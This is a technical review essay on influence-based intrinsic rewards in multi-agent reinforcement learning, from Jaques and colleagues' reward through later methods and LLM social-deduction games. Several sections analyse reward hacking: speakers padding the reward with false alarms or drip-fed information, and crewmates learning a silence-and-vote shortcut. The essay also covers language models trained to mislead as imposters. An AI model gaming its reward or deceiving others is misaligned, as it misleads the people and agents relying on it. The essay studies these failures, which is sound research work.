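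The second reason that Jaques and colleagues give holds only if the listener gets no extra reward, such as one for being influenced. The listener got none in the message experiment, but in the best setting for the basic Cleanup experiment, the influenced agents also received a reward for being influenced. The reason also fails under Eccles and colleagues' listening loss, which trains the listener to react whether or not reacting helps.

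Even when all these assumptions hold, the argument applies only to the listener. If agent A tells agent B about an apple that agent C was about to pick, B gains a point, C loses one, and the group gains nothing. The correlations between influence and individual reward cannot be used to tell whether one agent's gain was another's loss.

The problem is worse when agents share a stock of resources. Suppose a patch in Harvest has one apple left, with ten empty spots within two squares of it. At Harvest's regrowth rates, a second apple should appear after about 20 steps, and regrowth then speeds up. If a truthful message leads a listener to eat the last apple, the listener gains one point immediately but destroys the patch for the rest of the episode. Eating the apple may still be in the listener's interest, since another agent would probably take it soon. The message is true, influential and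 useful to the listener, but it leaves the group worse off.

### Information and its value

A message can also influence and help the listener but still waste the channel on something trivial. Suppose a speaker can send only one of two symbols each round and has two things it could report. One is a coin flip, and the listener receives a reward of 0.01 for guessing it correctly. The other is a hazard that occurs with probability 0.05 and reduces the listener's reward by 10 unless it takes shelter, which reduces its reward by 1.

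Without a message, the listener guesses the coin correctly half the time and earns 0.005 per round on average. With a report, it earns 0.01, a gain of 0.005. For the hazard, a listener without warnings does best by never sheltering, and loses 0.5 per round on average. Sheltering only after a true warning reduces that loss to 0.05, a gain of 0.45.

If the listener follows each code perfectly, the average influence reward equals the entropy of the symbols. For the coin this is ln 2, and for the hazard it is

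$$-0.05\ln 0.05 - 0.95\ln 0.95 = 0.199 \text{ nats}$$

| Code | Average influence reward (nats) | Listener's gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 0.005 |
| Hazard | 0.199 | 0.45 |

The coin code earns the speaker 3.5 times as much influence reward as the hazard code, although the hazard code is worth 90 times as much to the listener. An influence reward measures how unpredictable the listener's response is without the symbol. Serious hazards are often rare, which makes the response easy to predict and the reward small.

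Even though the coin report is worth only 0.01, a listener trained with an entropy bonus of 0.00305, the best weight for influential messages in Cleanup, would ideally follow it 96% of the time. The speaker would then earn 0.54 nats, still well above what it would earn with the hazard code.

The influence reward does put a ceiling on the listener's benefit. If R is the difference between the listener's best and worst possible payoffs and c is the average influence, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that a listener with no other information gains at most

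$$R\sqrt{c/2}$$

Without influence there is therefore no benefit, which fits Jaques and colleagues' view that influence is necessary. But the ceiling is 0.0059 for the coin and 3.15 for the hazard, so the stakes matter much more here than the amount of information.

The hazard code is also unstable if the speaker trains on influence alone. At first, a warning earns 3.00 nats and silence earns 0.05, because warnings are rare. The speaker can therefore earn more by adding false alarms. The listener will still shelter after a warning as long as more than 10% of warnings are true, since a 10% chance of losing 10 costs as much as the shelter. If every hazard gets a warning, the speaker can increase the number of warnings until they come in nearly half of all rounds:

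| Rounds with a warning | Average influence reward (nats) | Listener's gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (all true) | 0.199 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.562 | 0.25 |
| 45% | 0.688 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 |

The influence reward keeps rising until the listener gains nothing from the warnings. Beyond that point, the listener does better by ignoring them, and the speaker's reward collapses. Giving the speaker a stake in the listener's welfare might not help much. If the speaker shared all of the listener's costs, measured in apples, and had the influence weight of 4.8 from the Harvest message experiment, it would still do best by giving warnings in about 45% of rounds. The listener never does worse than it would by ignoring the speaker, which is consistent with Jaques and colleagues' defence, but it loses almost all the benefit the channel could have provided.

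These figures weight each symbol by its overall frequency. If the weights instead depended on what the speaker sees, the speaker would earn a reward only from the randomness of the false alarms. Later methods are meant to fix the problem by tying the reward to how well the listener does.

A related worry appears in the LessWrong comments on an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, which Rohin Shah posted on 24 June 2019. One commenter wondered whether a speaker might say that option B beats A, then that C beats B, and so on, instead of naming the best option immediately. The formula allows this. With 26 options, naming the best one earns a single reward of at most ln 26, or 3.26 nats. A speaker that says "next" or "stay" with equal probability on each step can earn 0.693 nats per step, so its total can pass 3.26 nats after five steps, while the listener is still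 trying the early options.

### Did the bonus just change the game?

A more basic objection in the same discussion is that the agents may not have learned to cooperate at all. A contributor named only as Cody, who summarised the paper for the newsletter, welcomed the finding that rewarding influence could produce apparently altruistic behaviour. Cody also noted that the influencers in the basic version were a constructed group of "quasi-altruistic agents" that gave up some concrete reward in exchange for the influence bonus. A reader didn't follow this point, and a commenter explained it with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

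Alice and Bob get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Now someone offers Alice an extra 5 per round for cooperating:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | Alice 2 + 5, Bob 2 | Alice 0 + 5, Bob 3 |
| Alice defects | Alice 3, Bob 0 | Alice 1, Bob 1 |

Alice now does better by cooperating whatever Bob does, and Bob does better by defecting, so in the new equilibrium she always cooperates and he always defects. This could not be an equilibrium of the original repeated game, because Alice would get 0 every round when she could guarantee herself 1 by defecting.

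Not counting the bonus, the pair's total rises from 2 under mutual defection to 3. It rises because Alice is no longer tempted, although neither player has learned to reciprocate, to trust the other or to resist temptation. The example therefore challenges Jaques and colleagues' inference, from the structure of Cleanup and Harvest, that agents with a higher collective return must have learned to cooperate more effectively.

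The pair's total payoff does not always rise, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* labels the payoffs T for the lone defector, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for the lone cooperator. Alice always prefers to cooperate if the bonus exceeds both T − R and P − S, but the pair's total rises only if S + T is greater than 2P. If S were −3 instead of 0, a bonus of 5 would still make Alice cooperate, and the total would fall from 2 to 0. Another commenter reported that Jaques thought the effect on altruism probably depended on the environment.

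Some bonuses leave the best policies unchanged. As *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* notes, Ng and colleagues gave a general answer in 1999 to which changes to a reward have this property. The standard form assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and pays

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from s to s′. Over a whole episode these payments cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state, so they cannot make one policy better than another. This also holds for each player in a game if we keep the others' policies fixed. The influence reward does not have this form. Its average is never negative, so an agent that keeps signalling and returning to the same state keeps gaining. It can therefore change which policies are best and where the equilibria lie.

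According to the comments, the objection leads to two predictions. First, the influence reward should produce cooperation only in tragedies of the commons, where selfish agents exhaust a shared resource. Second, any extra reward that affects the agents' actions might work equally well. According to the reply, influencers may exploit the shared resource less because they spend more effort finding and sending information. This is plausible in Harvest, where a group does better when one of its members fails to learn to collect apples.

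Evidence on the first prediction is mixed. The prediction fits the failure of the influence reward in Eccles and colleagues' cooperative tasks, where there was no stock to preserve, although the lack of any incentive to send informative symbols may explain that failure better. The box test goes against the prediction, because the influence reward led the agent to help its partner even though the apples never ran out.

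### The reply from the message experiment

The message experiment is the best evidence against the second prediction. It rewarded only the message output for influence, which is like rewarding Alice for what she says while leaving her payoffs for cooperating and defecting unchanged. The agents still earned a higher collective return than their controls.

The message and acting outputs shared layers, however, so the separation was only partial. Multiplying the message output's weight in training by its influence weight gives a very rough estimate that, in training those layers, one nat of influence counted about as much as a fifth of an apple in Cleanup and a third in Harvest. Training the shared layers on influence could help the acting output if they learned useful features of other agents, or it could hinder the agent's learning to collect apples. In Harvest, either effect might raise the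 collective return.

In both games, the entropy bonus on the acting output was also about 12 times as large for the influence agents as for the controls. So although the influence agents' acting output received no reward for influence, it received a larger reward for behaving unpredictably.

Distraction alone probably doesn't explain the scores in Harvest. If agents preserved the apples mainly because the influence bonus distracted them, the largest bonus should have helped most. But the learned-model agents, which had by far the largest influence weight on their actions, scored much lower than the basic version. They also scored lower than the message agents, whose actions earned no influence reward. This evidence is weak, because the versions differ in several other ways and the weights don't show how much influence reward the agents earned.

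### An unrelated bonus of equal size

The three main experiments don't test the second prediction directly, because none had a control group that received an unrelated bonus of equal size in place of the influence reward.

The entropy bonus is the closest comparison, since it changes an agent's behaviour without referring to other agents. The random search tuned its weight for every method, and the controls still did worse, even in the basic experiment, where their bonus was much larger. But these bonuses are small. With ten possible actions, the largest published weight, 0.00495, would add at most 0.011 per step, compared with 0.08 from the basic influence reward in the worked example.

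A better control would give agents a bonus for influencing a dummy. For messages, the designer could save a frozen copy of a listener's network and keep it out of the game. On each step, the copy would receive the real listener's observation and the speaker's symbol, and the speaker's bonus would be the usual KL divergence, measuring how much the symbol shifted the copy's policy. The designer would scale this bonus so that its average matched that of the real influence reward. The speaker would have as much incentive to vary its symbols, but the bonus would no longer depend on how any real listener responds.

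If this bonus raised the collective return as much as the influence reward did, the gain would not be caused by influence over real agents. Cleanup would be a more informative test than Harvest, because a distracted agent in Harvest helps others by leaving apples to regrow, while one in Cleanup helps nobody unless it happens to clean the river.

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how intrinsic rewards change the behaviour of single agents. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of intrinsic reward in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid-world games. They warn of reward hacking, where an agent pursues the added reward at the expense of playing the game properly, and describe their study as a first step towards finding out how much intrinsic rewards change what agents do.

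Another useful test would be to remove the influence reward after training and let the agents keep learning. Alice would go back to defecting without that reward, but agents that had found a code that benefits both speaker and listener would have a reason to keep using it.

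## Later rewards that tie influence to success at the task

An influence reward is the same whether the influence helps or harms, so an obvious fix is to add a measure of success at the task. Since 2022, researchers have tried several ways of doing this and have also worked on other faults, such as counting influence over only a single step or spreading it over too many targets. Most of these methods give all the agents one shared team reward and train them centrally, with access to everyone's observations and actions. An agent in such a team gains nothing by free-riding, so the methods mainly address coordination rather than conflicts of interest.

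### Coordinated on the wrong plan

Li, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *PMIC*, argue that rewarding mutual information can hold a team back, because agents can be tightly coordinated on a poor plan. In their example, Wildlife Rescue, two agents each choose an animal to rescue, and the team receives:

| | Partner rescues A | Partner rescues B | Partner rescues C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
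| Rescue B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Rescue C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to rescue A. But early in training, when the partner still chooses at random, choosing A yields −6.3 on average, B yields −5.7 and C yields 3.7, so both agents learn to choose C. An agent can then get 6 instead of 5 by switching to B, and its partner does best by switching to B too. The pair now gets 7 and keeps choosing B, because switching to A increases an agent's expected reward only if its partner chooses A at least 47% of the time.

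An influence reward doesn't help them escape. Suppose one agent leads, the other follows, and they rescue B together half the time and C together the other half. They earn 6 on average, and the mutual information between their choices is 0.693 nats. A pair that always rescues A earns 11, but the mutual information is zero. In experiments on this game, agents trained with two methods that maximise mutual information settled on the poorer rescues more often than agents trained with Li and colleagues' method.

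Their method, Progressive Mutual Information Collaboration (PMIC), keeps two stores of past episodes. An episode goes into the good store if its return beats both the recent average and the worst episode already there. Otherwise it goes into the bad store. One network learns from the good episodes to estimate the mutual information between the state of the world s and the agents' joint action u, and a second network does the same for the bad episodes. Every agent then receives the team reward plus

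$$r_t^{\text{PMIC}} = \alpha\, I_{\text{good}}(s_t; u_t) - \beta\, I_{\text{bad}}(s_t; u_t)$$

The first estimate is high when the team's current behaviour resembles its best episodes, and the second is high when it resembles its worse ones. In effect, the team learns to imitate its successes and avoid its failures.

Li and colleagues tested both halves of the formula. When they trained the first network only on episodes in which both agents rescued A, it quickly guided new agents to A. When they trained it on episodes in which both rescued C, the new agents settled on a poor outcome. They also began penalising mutual information after 2 million steps in agents that were already stuck, and the agents' rewards gradually rose. Replacing the two stores with a single mixed one made the method worse.

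However, PMIC no longer measures influence between agents. In the earlier example where an apple causes both agents' actions, the original reward is zero, but PMIC's measure is 0.693 nats because the joint action reveals whether the apple is there. This may not matter to a designer who only wants the team to do well, but it means PMIC's results provide little evidence about influence itself.

Sorting whole episodes also assigns credit coarsely. If a team wins despite one agent getting in the others' way, the whole episode goes into the good store, including the obstruction. Li and colleagues list the simplicity of this sorting among the method's limitations, along with the method's sensitivity to α and β and the lack of any theory of when it converges.

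### Being in a position to influence

Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that influence depends on the situation. A robot directly in another's path can affect it strongly, whereas a robot on the far side of the room cannot. Their method, SCIC, rewards agents for reaching situations of the first kind. The influence of agent i on agent j is the mutual information between i's action and j's next state, given i's own state:

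$$CI_t^{ij} = I(S_{t+1}^j; A_t^i \mid s_t^i), \qquad r_t^i = r_t^{\text{team}} + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} CI_t^{ij}$$

To calculate influence, the method replaces the agent's real policy with one that picks every action equally often, which the paper calls an intervention. A learned model predicts agent j's next state for 64 sampled actions, and a second network estimates the mutual information from these predictions.

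With even weights, an agent that always takes the same action no longer loses the bonus. In the worked example, if we treat the influenced agent's response as its next state, an influencer that always moves or always stays gets 0.368 nats instead of zero. The amount depends only on the situation, not on what the agent does in it, so SCIC is closer to empowerment over another agent than to a reward for influence the agent actually exerts.

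With this bonus, an agent at the entrance to an apple patch no longer has to block it unpredictably to be rewarded. It only has to stand where it could block the way, so it has a reason to stay there whether or not its presence is useful. Du and colleagues say their method leads agents to states where they can affect others positively, but only the team reward, not the bonus, distinguishes positive effects from negative ones.

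The intervention also guards against common causes, though perhaps not completely. The substituted actions are random, so they don't depend on anything else in the situation. But the model that predicts j's next state is trained on stored play from many earlier versions of the agents. If i and j both changed their policies halfway through training, their behaviour would be correlated in that data, and the model's predictions could reflect this correlation rather than influence. The basic version of the original method avoids this problem by running the other agent's actual network.

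Du and colleagues tested SCIC in the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a set of simple two-dimensional worlds where agents chase prey, cover landmarks or spread out along a line. They built it on MADDPG, a standard learning method in which each agent has its own policy but a central network evaluates all their actions during training. In a chase with five predators, the agents did clearly worse when the substituted actions were sampled from stored play instead of uniformly. A bonus weight of 0.01 worked best among the five they tried, which ranged from 0 to 0.5.

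### Looking further ahead and checking the outcome

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that SCIC measures effects only on the next step and rewards harmful effects as much as useful ones. They give the example of a predator that steps aside for a teammate. The teammate may be no better placed on the next step, but a few steps later it can reach a position from which to catch the prey. A predator that cuts across its teammate's route also has a large effect, but a harmful one.

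Their method starts from the action that an agent took and 64 alternatives. A learned model of the environment plays each one forward for three steps. The other agents' actions stay fixed on the first step, and after that every agent follows its current policy, so the effects of the first action can spread. The influence score of agent i is the average distance between its teammates' futures after the real action and after the alternatives:

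$$\text{score}_i(t) = \frac{1}{K(N-1)} \sum_{h,\,j,\,k} w_h\, \big\| z_j^{\text{real}}(t+h) - z_j^{(k)}(t+h) \big\|$$

Here z_j describes teammate j, for instance its position and velocity. The sum runs over each step ahead h, each teammate j and each of the K alternatives k. N is the number of agents, and the weights w_h add up to 1. Like SCIC, this formula can reward an agent that always does the same thing.

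Yu and colleagues then multiply the score by a gate, which depends on whether the step went better than expected for the team:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad r_{i,t}^{\text{int}} = \lambda\, \kappa(A_t)\, c_i(t)$$

V is an estimate of the future team reward, and c is the rescaled score, which is at most 5. The gate κ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as A increases. It is 0.5 when A is at its average, 0.88 when A is two standard deviations above average, and 0.12 when A is two below.

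The gate reduces the reward for harmful influence but never makes it negative. With λ at 0.05, an agent with the maximum score earns 0.030 on a very bad step (two standard deviations below average), while an agent with a score of 1 earns 0.025 on an average step. A strong disruption can therefore earn a larger bonus than mild help, although the team reward also falls when the disruption does damage. All agents share the same gate, so an agent can also earn a bonus for a useless effect when a teammate does something useful on the same step. Yu and colleagues tried a separate gate for each agent, but it did no better.

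They also prove that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if that policy beats every other by more than the maximum total bonus. With five agents and their settings for the particle worlds, that maximum is 25 points of discounted return. In the five-agent chase, MAGIC beat agents with no bonus by 23.5 points. Many policies will usually be nearly as good as the best one, so the guarantee probably matters little in practice.

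Looking further ahead helps only while the model's predictions hold up. Yu and colleagues varied the number of steps on three maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle:

| Steps ahead | Battles won | How well the model separates large effects from small ones (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 88.8% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 86.3% | 0.82 |
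| 8 | 74.7% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 68.2% | 0.49 |

Agents with no influence bonus won 75.6% of battles on the same maps, so looking eight or ten steps ahead was worse than leaving the bonus out. Randomness in the environment causes a similar failure. When Yu and colleagues added heavy noise to the movements in the five-agent chase, MAGIC's return fell to 22.8, about the same as the 21.4 that agents with no bonus earned. Without the gate, MAGIC's return fell to 14.2, so the gate limits the damage from a bad influence estimate.

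### How the original reward compares

Yu and colleagues also ran the original influence reward and the later methods on the same base learner, with five random seeds each. These are the final team returns in the particle worlds (higher is better, including for the negative numbers):

| Bonus | Chase, 5 agents | Chase, 10 agents | Covering landmarks | Mixed cooperation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
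| None | 34.1 | 15.3 | −24.5 | −2.3 |
| Original influence reward | 42.9 | 26.8 | −23.9 | −1.3 |
| PMIC | 44.6 | 31.5 | −25.2 | −1.2 |
| SCIC | 45.4 | 34.9 | −22.8 | −1.1 |
| MAGIC | 57.6 | 51.2 | −18.8 | −0.7 |

The original reward still performs fairly well. It raised the return by 26% in the five-agent chase and 75% in the ten-agent one. PMIC and SCIC improved on it by only 4% and 6% with five agents, but by 18% and 30% with ten. In the landmark task, the original reward's advantage over no bonus was too small to be reliable, but PMIC did no better than no bonus either. MAGIC beat the original reward by 34% with five agents and 91% with ten.

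Most of that improvement seems to come from predicting several steps ahead. In the five-agent chase, MAGIC scored 41.8 with the gate and one step of prediction, slightly below the original reward. It scored 47.3 with three steps and no gate, and 57.6 with three steps and the gate. The gate's check on whether influence is useful therefore helped considerably when the method could detect delayed effects, but there is no sign that it helped by itself.

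Du and colleagues also compared SCIC with the original reward, giving the influence bonus to every agent. SCIC did better in their landmark and line tasks and in their chases with three, four and five predators, though its advantage was smaller with four. Li and colleagues tried the mutual information between pairs of agents' actions in their own two-store system, and it worked less well than their measure. The original reward measures this mutual information on average, but they did not test that reward itself.

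All of these comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival method, and none uses Cleanup or Harvest. The original reward's inventors designed it for agents with separate rewards, so the comparisons also test it outside its intended setting. The ranking of the later methods also varies between studies. Li and colleagues found that adding PMIC to their base learner improved results on StarCraft maps. Yu and colleagues later used a different base learner on six StarCraft maps and found that agents with PMIC won 69.4% of battles on average, compared with 73.3% for agents with no bonus. PMIC did worse than no bonus on five of the six maps. SCIC won 78.1% and MAGIC 86.0%, but Yu and colleagues left the original reward out of the StarCraft comparison.

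### Pushing the same box

Agents can have a lot of influence and still achieve nothing if each directs it at something different. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Lee and Han, 2025) illustrates this with a task called Push-2-Box. Two agents share a room with two boxes, and a box barely moves unless both push it. The team gets 100 points if either box reaches a wall and loses 1 point if time runs out first. Agents that explore separately almost never discover that the boxes can move.

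Park and colleagues measure influence on parts of the world instead of on other agents. For each number d in the description of the state, such as a box's horizontal position, they compare how much it changes after the agents' real actions with how much it would change if one agent acted at random:

$$\text{Inf}_t^d = \sum_i \Big\{ \big|\hat s_{t+1}^d(s_t, a_t) - s_t^d\big| - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a^i}\big|\hat s_{t+1}^d(s_t, \tilde a^i, a_t^{-i}) - s_t^d\big| \Big\}$$

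Suppose a box moves one unit if both agents push and stays still otherwise, and an agent acting at random pushes a quarter of the time. When both push, each agent's contribution is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the total is 1.5. When only one pushes, the total is −0.25, because the box would sometimes have moved if the agent that didn't push had acted at random. Unlike a KL divergence, this measure can penalise a failure to join in.

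The bonus also grows when the agents keep changing the same thing. A running total e records past influence on each part of the state, with older influence fading:

$$e_t^d = \gamma e_{t-1}^d + \text{Inf}_t^d, \qquad r_t^{\text{FIM}} = \sum_d w_d\, \text{Inf}_t^d\, \max(e_{t-1}^d, 1)$$

With γ at 0.9, equal weights and an influence of 1 on each step, a pair that pushes one box for ten steps earns 35.9, while a pair that switches boxes on every step earns 17.1.

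The weights w_d are larger for parts of the state that have varied little so far. The agents' own positions change constantly while the boxes' positions hardly change, so the weights direct the agents towards the boxes. Only the full method solved Push-2-Box. It failed when either the running total or the weights were removed. Four other methods also failed, including one that its designers had set up to target the boxes, but the four did not include the original influence reward. Park and colleagues also report improvements over earlier methods in StarCraft battles and simulated football, where the agents received a reward only for the final result.

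The connection to success is looser here than in PMIC or MAGIC. The weights are based on a guess that whatever is hard to change is worth changing. That is true of the boxes, but agents would put just as much effort into moving a heavy object that was irrelevant to the task. The formula also measures the size of a change but not its direction, so agents earn as much for pushing a box back and forth as for pushing it to the wall. The method is best understood as a way to help a team find a rare reward, which then has to guide further learning.

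### A share of what the other agent gains

*PIMAEX* differs from the methods above because its agents have individual rewards. Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, wanted agents to help one another explore, so they gave each agent a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and let its peers earn a share. The agents influence one another through messages, and agent j receives

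$$r_j = \sum_{k \neq j} \Big[\alpha\, PI_{j \to k} + \beta\, PI_{j \to k}\, r_k + \gamma\, VI_{j \to k}\Big]$$

PI measures how far j's message shifts k's policy, so the α term is essentially the original influence reward. The β term is new and multiplies this shift by k's own reward, including its curiosity reward. If a message shifts k's policy by 0.368 nats, j earns 0.368 from this term if k then earns 1 point, and nothing if k earns nothing. The γ term uses VI, the difference between the return k expects after the message and the return it would expect on average after other messages.

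The β term gives no reward for influence that leaves the other agent with zero reward, but it penalises harm only if the other agent's reward is negative. An agent that lures another away from an apple therefore gets zero from this term rather than a penalty.

The γ term is also flawed because it rewards the speaker for good news. In the earlier example, the listener loses 10 points if a hazard hits it unsheltered and 1 point for taking shelter. If warnings are honest, the listener expects −1 after a warning and 0 after silence. VI is therefore −1 for a warning and +1 for silence, so a speaker trained only on this term would learn to stay silent, even though warning of a hazard saves the listener 9 points.

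Kölle and colleagues tested each term separately in a game called Consume/Explore. Each of four agents has its own production line, which delivers items every ten steps, and consuming an item earns 1 point. An agent can also explore, which earns no points immediately but counts towards a higher yield for everyone. Each increase in yield takes 2,000 successful explorations, and an attempt is certain to succeed only if at least two agents explore at once.

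All three versions earned more than agents with curiosity alone. The β version earned the most, and its rewards varied much less between episodes. Since the α version is the original influence reward plus curiosity, this is another direct comparison that favours a later design, though Kölle and colleagues used only three seeds and one task. The α agents explored more than any others, while the β agents seemed to divide the work, with two exploring and two mostly consuming. The method was meant to increase exploration, but sharing in a peer's rewards raised the group's return without doing so.

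Kölle and colleagues describe the game as a sequential social dilemma, but with their settings the temptation to free-ride is weak. Production starts at one item every ten steps and can rise to five, so consuming everything takes between one and five of every ten steps. A failed exploration carries no penalty. An agent can therefore explore at least half the time without losing any items, and it benefits from the higher yield itself. The main difficulty is discovering that exploration pays off much later. The experiment doesn't show that the β term would lead an agent in Cleanup to leave the apples and go to the river.

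### Control over one's own future

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* takes a different approach, with no task reward at all. An agent in this framework seeks control over its own future state and treats the other agents' actions as noise that interferes with it. A self-interested ("egoistic") agent n chooses the action that leads to the highest empowerment for itself. An "altruistic" agent chooses the action that leads to the highest empowerment for another agent m:

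$$\pi_{\text{altruistic}}^{(n)}(x) = \arg\max_{u^{(n)}} \mathcal{E}^{(m)}\big(f(x, u)\big)$$

where f gives the next state of the whole system.

In the earlier example, agent k could earn influence reward by unpredictably blocking the entrance to an apple patch. If k were altruistic in this sense, it would always leave the entrance clear, because agent j could then either go in or stay out (1 bit of empowerment), whereas j can only stay out when the entrance is blocked (0 bits).

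In the first experiment, an elastic cord connects the tips of two pendulums, and each agent can turn only its own pendulum. When both agents are egoistic and one is much stronger, the stronger one swings upright and holds the weaker one down. When they are similarly strong, both can get upright, though each then usually has less empowerment than a dominant agent would. If one agent is altruistic, the other can get upright even when it is too weak to do so alone.

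The second experiment uses a simulated flock of 125 agents that tend to align with their neighbours. Without empowerment, they all end up heading the same way, and each loses most of its control over its direction. Egoistic agents form two streams moving in opposite directions. When 99 agents in a flock of 100 try to empower a single leader, they line up with one another and the leader travels in the opposite direction.

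An agent can have more options and still do badly. In Harvest, an altruistic agent might leave every path open for a neighbour that is about to strip the last patch. The method also requires equations for how the whole system moves, which designers have for pendulums but usually lack for complicated games.

### Whose success counts

The repairs differ in what they require:

| Method | Rewards in the tests | What training or control requires |
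|---|---|---|
| PMIC | shared by the team | the full state, all actions and each episode's team return |
| SCIC | shared by the team | other agents' states and a learned model of them |
| MAGIC | shared by the team | the full state and a learned model of it |
| Focusing Influence Mechanism | shared by the team | the full state and a learned model of it |
| PIMAEX | individual | payments based on the influenced agent's policy, reward or expected return |
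| Multi-agent empowerment | none | equations of motion for the whole system |

Yu and colleagues estimate that MAGIC also takes longer to train, by about 10% compared with SCIC and by 27% to 38% compared with the same learners with no bonus. The extra computation ends with training, because the finished agents act only on what they can see.

The shared reward is the more serious limitation. With a team reward, an agent that cleans the river in Cleanup gets credit for every extra apple that grows, so it has no incentive to leave the cleaning to others. Starting with a team reward therefore removes much of the problem that Jaques and colleagues set out to solve.

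It isn't obvious how to apply these fixes to Cleanup or Harvest, because a gate like MAGIC's has to measure somebody's success. Measuring the influencer's own success would reward an agent for driving a rival off a patch and eating the apples. Measuring the influenced agent's success would require access to that agent's rewards, and would still reward a message that sends the agent to the last apple in a patch. Measuring the group's success would avoid rewarding either behavior but would require access to every agent's rewards.

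PIMAEX offers a partial way around this, since each agent could work out privately how much a peer's message had helped it and then reward the peer. The designer can enforce those rewards during training, but agents with different owners would have a reason to give too little. Each agent could instead estimate the others' rewards from its own experience, as Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose do for inequity aversion. None of the papers discussed here combines such estimates with an influence reward.

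## Influence rewards for agents built on language models

In the symbol experiments, a speaker had at most nine symbols, so researchers could calculate influence by trying each one on the listener. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens, far too many to average over. Researchers who reward language models for influencing one another have instead compared the listener before and after a message, sampled a few other sentences the speaker might have written, or deleted the message and run the listener again.

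Much of this work uses social deduction games, where a majority tries to identify a few hidden opponents by talking and voting. The designer knows the hidden roles, so the reward can depend on whether a message helps listeners identify the opponents. The opponents, however, win by misleading the majority.

### Moving beliefs towards the right suspect

Sarkar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a text version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates and one imposter move between rooms. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting the imposter out, and the imposter wins by killing crewmates until only one is left. When a player reports a body, each survivor speaks twice, in up to 20 tokens, and then everyone votes. The players are language models with 1.5 billion parameters.

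Before the discussion and after every message, the game asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for, and records the probability it gives to the true imposter q. The speaker's reward is the change in the sum of these probabilities since the previous survey, at time t′:

$$B_t = \sum_{k \in C_t} \pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k), \qquad r_t = B_t - B_{t'}$$

C is the set of living crewmates and τ is everything crewmate k has seen and heard. If three crewmates assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the imposter, and a message raises the first two to 0.4 and 0.6, the speaker earns 0.5. A message that shifts their suspicion from the imposter to an innocent player earns a negative reward. Only the new message is added between surveys, so the difference reasonably measures its immediate effect.

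Sarkar and colleagues' reward averages zero for a speaker that accuses at random, whereas the original KL formula, applied to the listener's beliefs, would give a positive reward. Suppose a listener thinks four suspects are equally likely to be the culprit, and an accusation raises the accused player's probability to 0.5. The KL formula would give the speaker 0.144 nats for every accusation. Sarkar and colleagues' reward is 0.25 when the accusation is correct, which happens a quarter of the time, and −0.083 otherwise. A speaker that has seen the culprit and reliably names them keeps its full reward, however predictable it is.

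The crewmates also learn to interpret what they have seen and heard. Their listening loss at each survey is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the true imposter. Untrained models won fewer than 20% of games, even with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards did better, and adding the listening loss raised the win rate sharply. The full method won twice as often as reinforcement learning alone, but Sarkar and colleagues describe the gain from the speaking reward as relatively small. The models already shared their suspicions in coherent English, and learning to listen made those messages more useful. In Eccles and colleagues' experiments with symbols, a listening loss also worked better than a reward for the speaker's influence.

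When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates together, the crewmates learned the shortcut of staying silent, so that only the imposter spoke, and then voting out whoever had spoken. The researchers prevented this by freezing one crewmate, which would not follow the convention.

### A reward for reading and a reward for influence

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) separate working out hidden roles from changing what other players do. They first tried rewarding only wins, in six games, but the results were erratic. In Werewolf, where villagers try to vote out the wolves among them, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. A single win or loss gives little indication of which messages and votes helped.

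Their reading reward requires an agent to write down its beliefs at chosen points, for example as a list of suspected wolves. The simulator scores a list with the F1 measure:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{wolves correctly named}}{\text{players named} + \text{actual wolves}}$$

With two wolves in the game, naming one wolf and one villager scores 0.5, and naming both wolves and one villager scores 0.8. A guess at a single role scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The reading reward is the average of these scores over the game.

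For the influence reward, the game records what each public message is intended to achieve, u, and compares it with the other players' later actions, A, and the hidden roles, z:

$$R_{\text{inf}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_{(i,t) \in \mathcal{E}} m\big(u_{i,t},\, A_{-i,t+1},\, z\big)$$

The sum runs over ℰ, the set of scored messages. For villagers, m measures how much other players follow the speaker's lead towards exiling a wolf. For wolves, it measures whether villagers vote for one another or avoid voting for wolves. Zhang and colleagues give no exact formula for m. If m is the share of other players who vote for the wolf that the speaker named, it equals 0.8 when four out of five do so.

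A player who would have voted for that wolf anyway may still count as a follower. If the wolf has contradicted itself in public, for example, everyone may vote against it whatever the speaker says. The original counterfactual calculation avoided this common-cause problem. In the full-game experiments, one policy also plays every villager, so players who read the same discussion could score well by independently choosing the same suspect, without persuading anyone.

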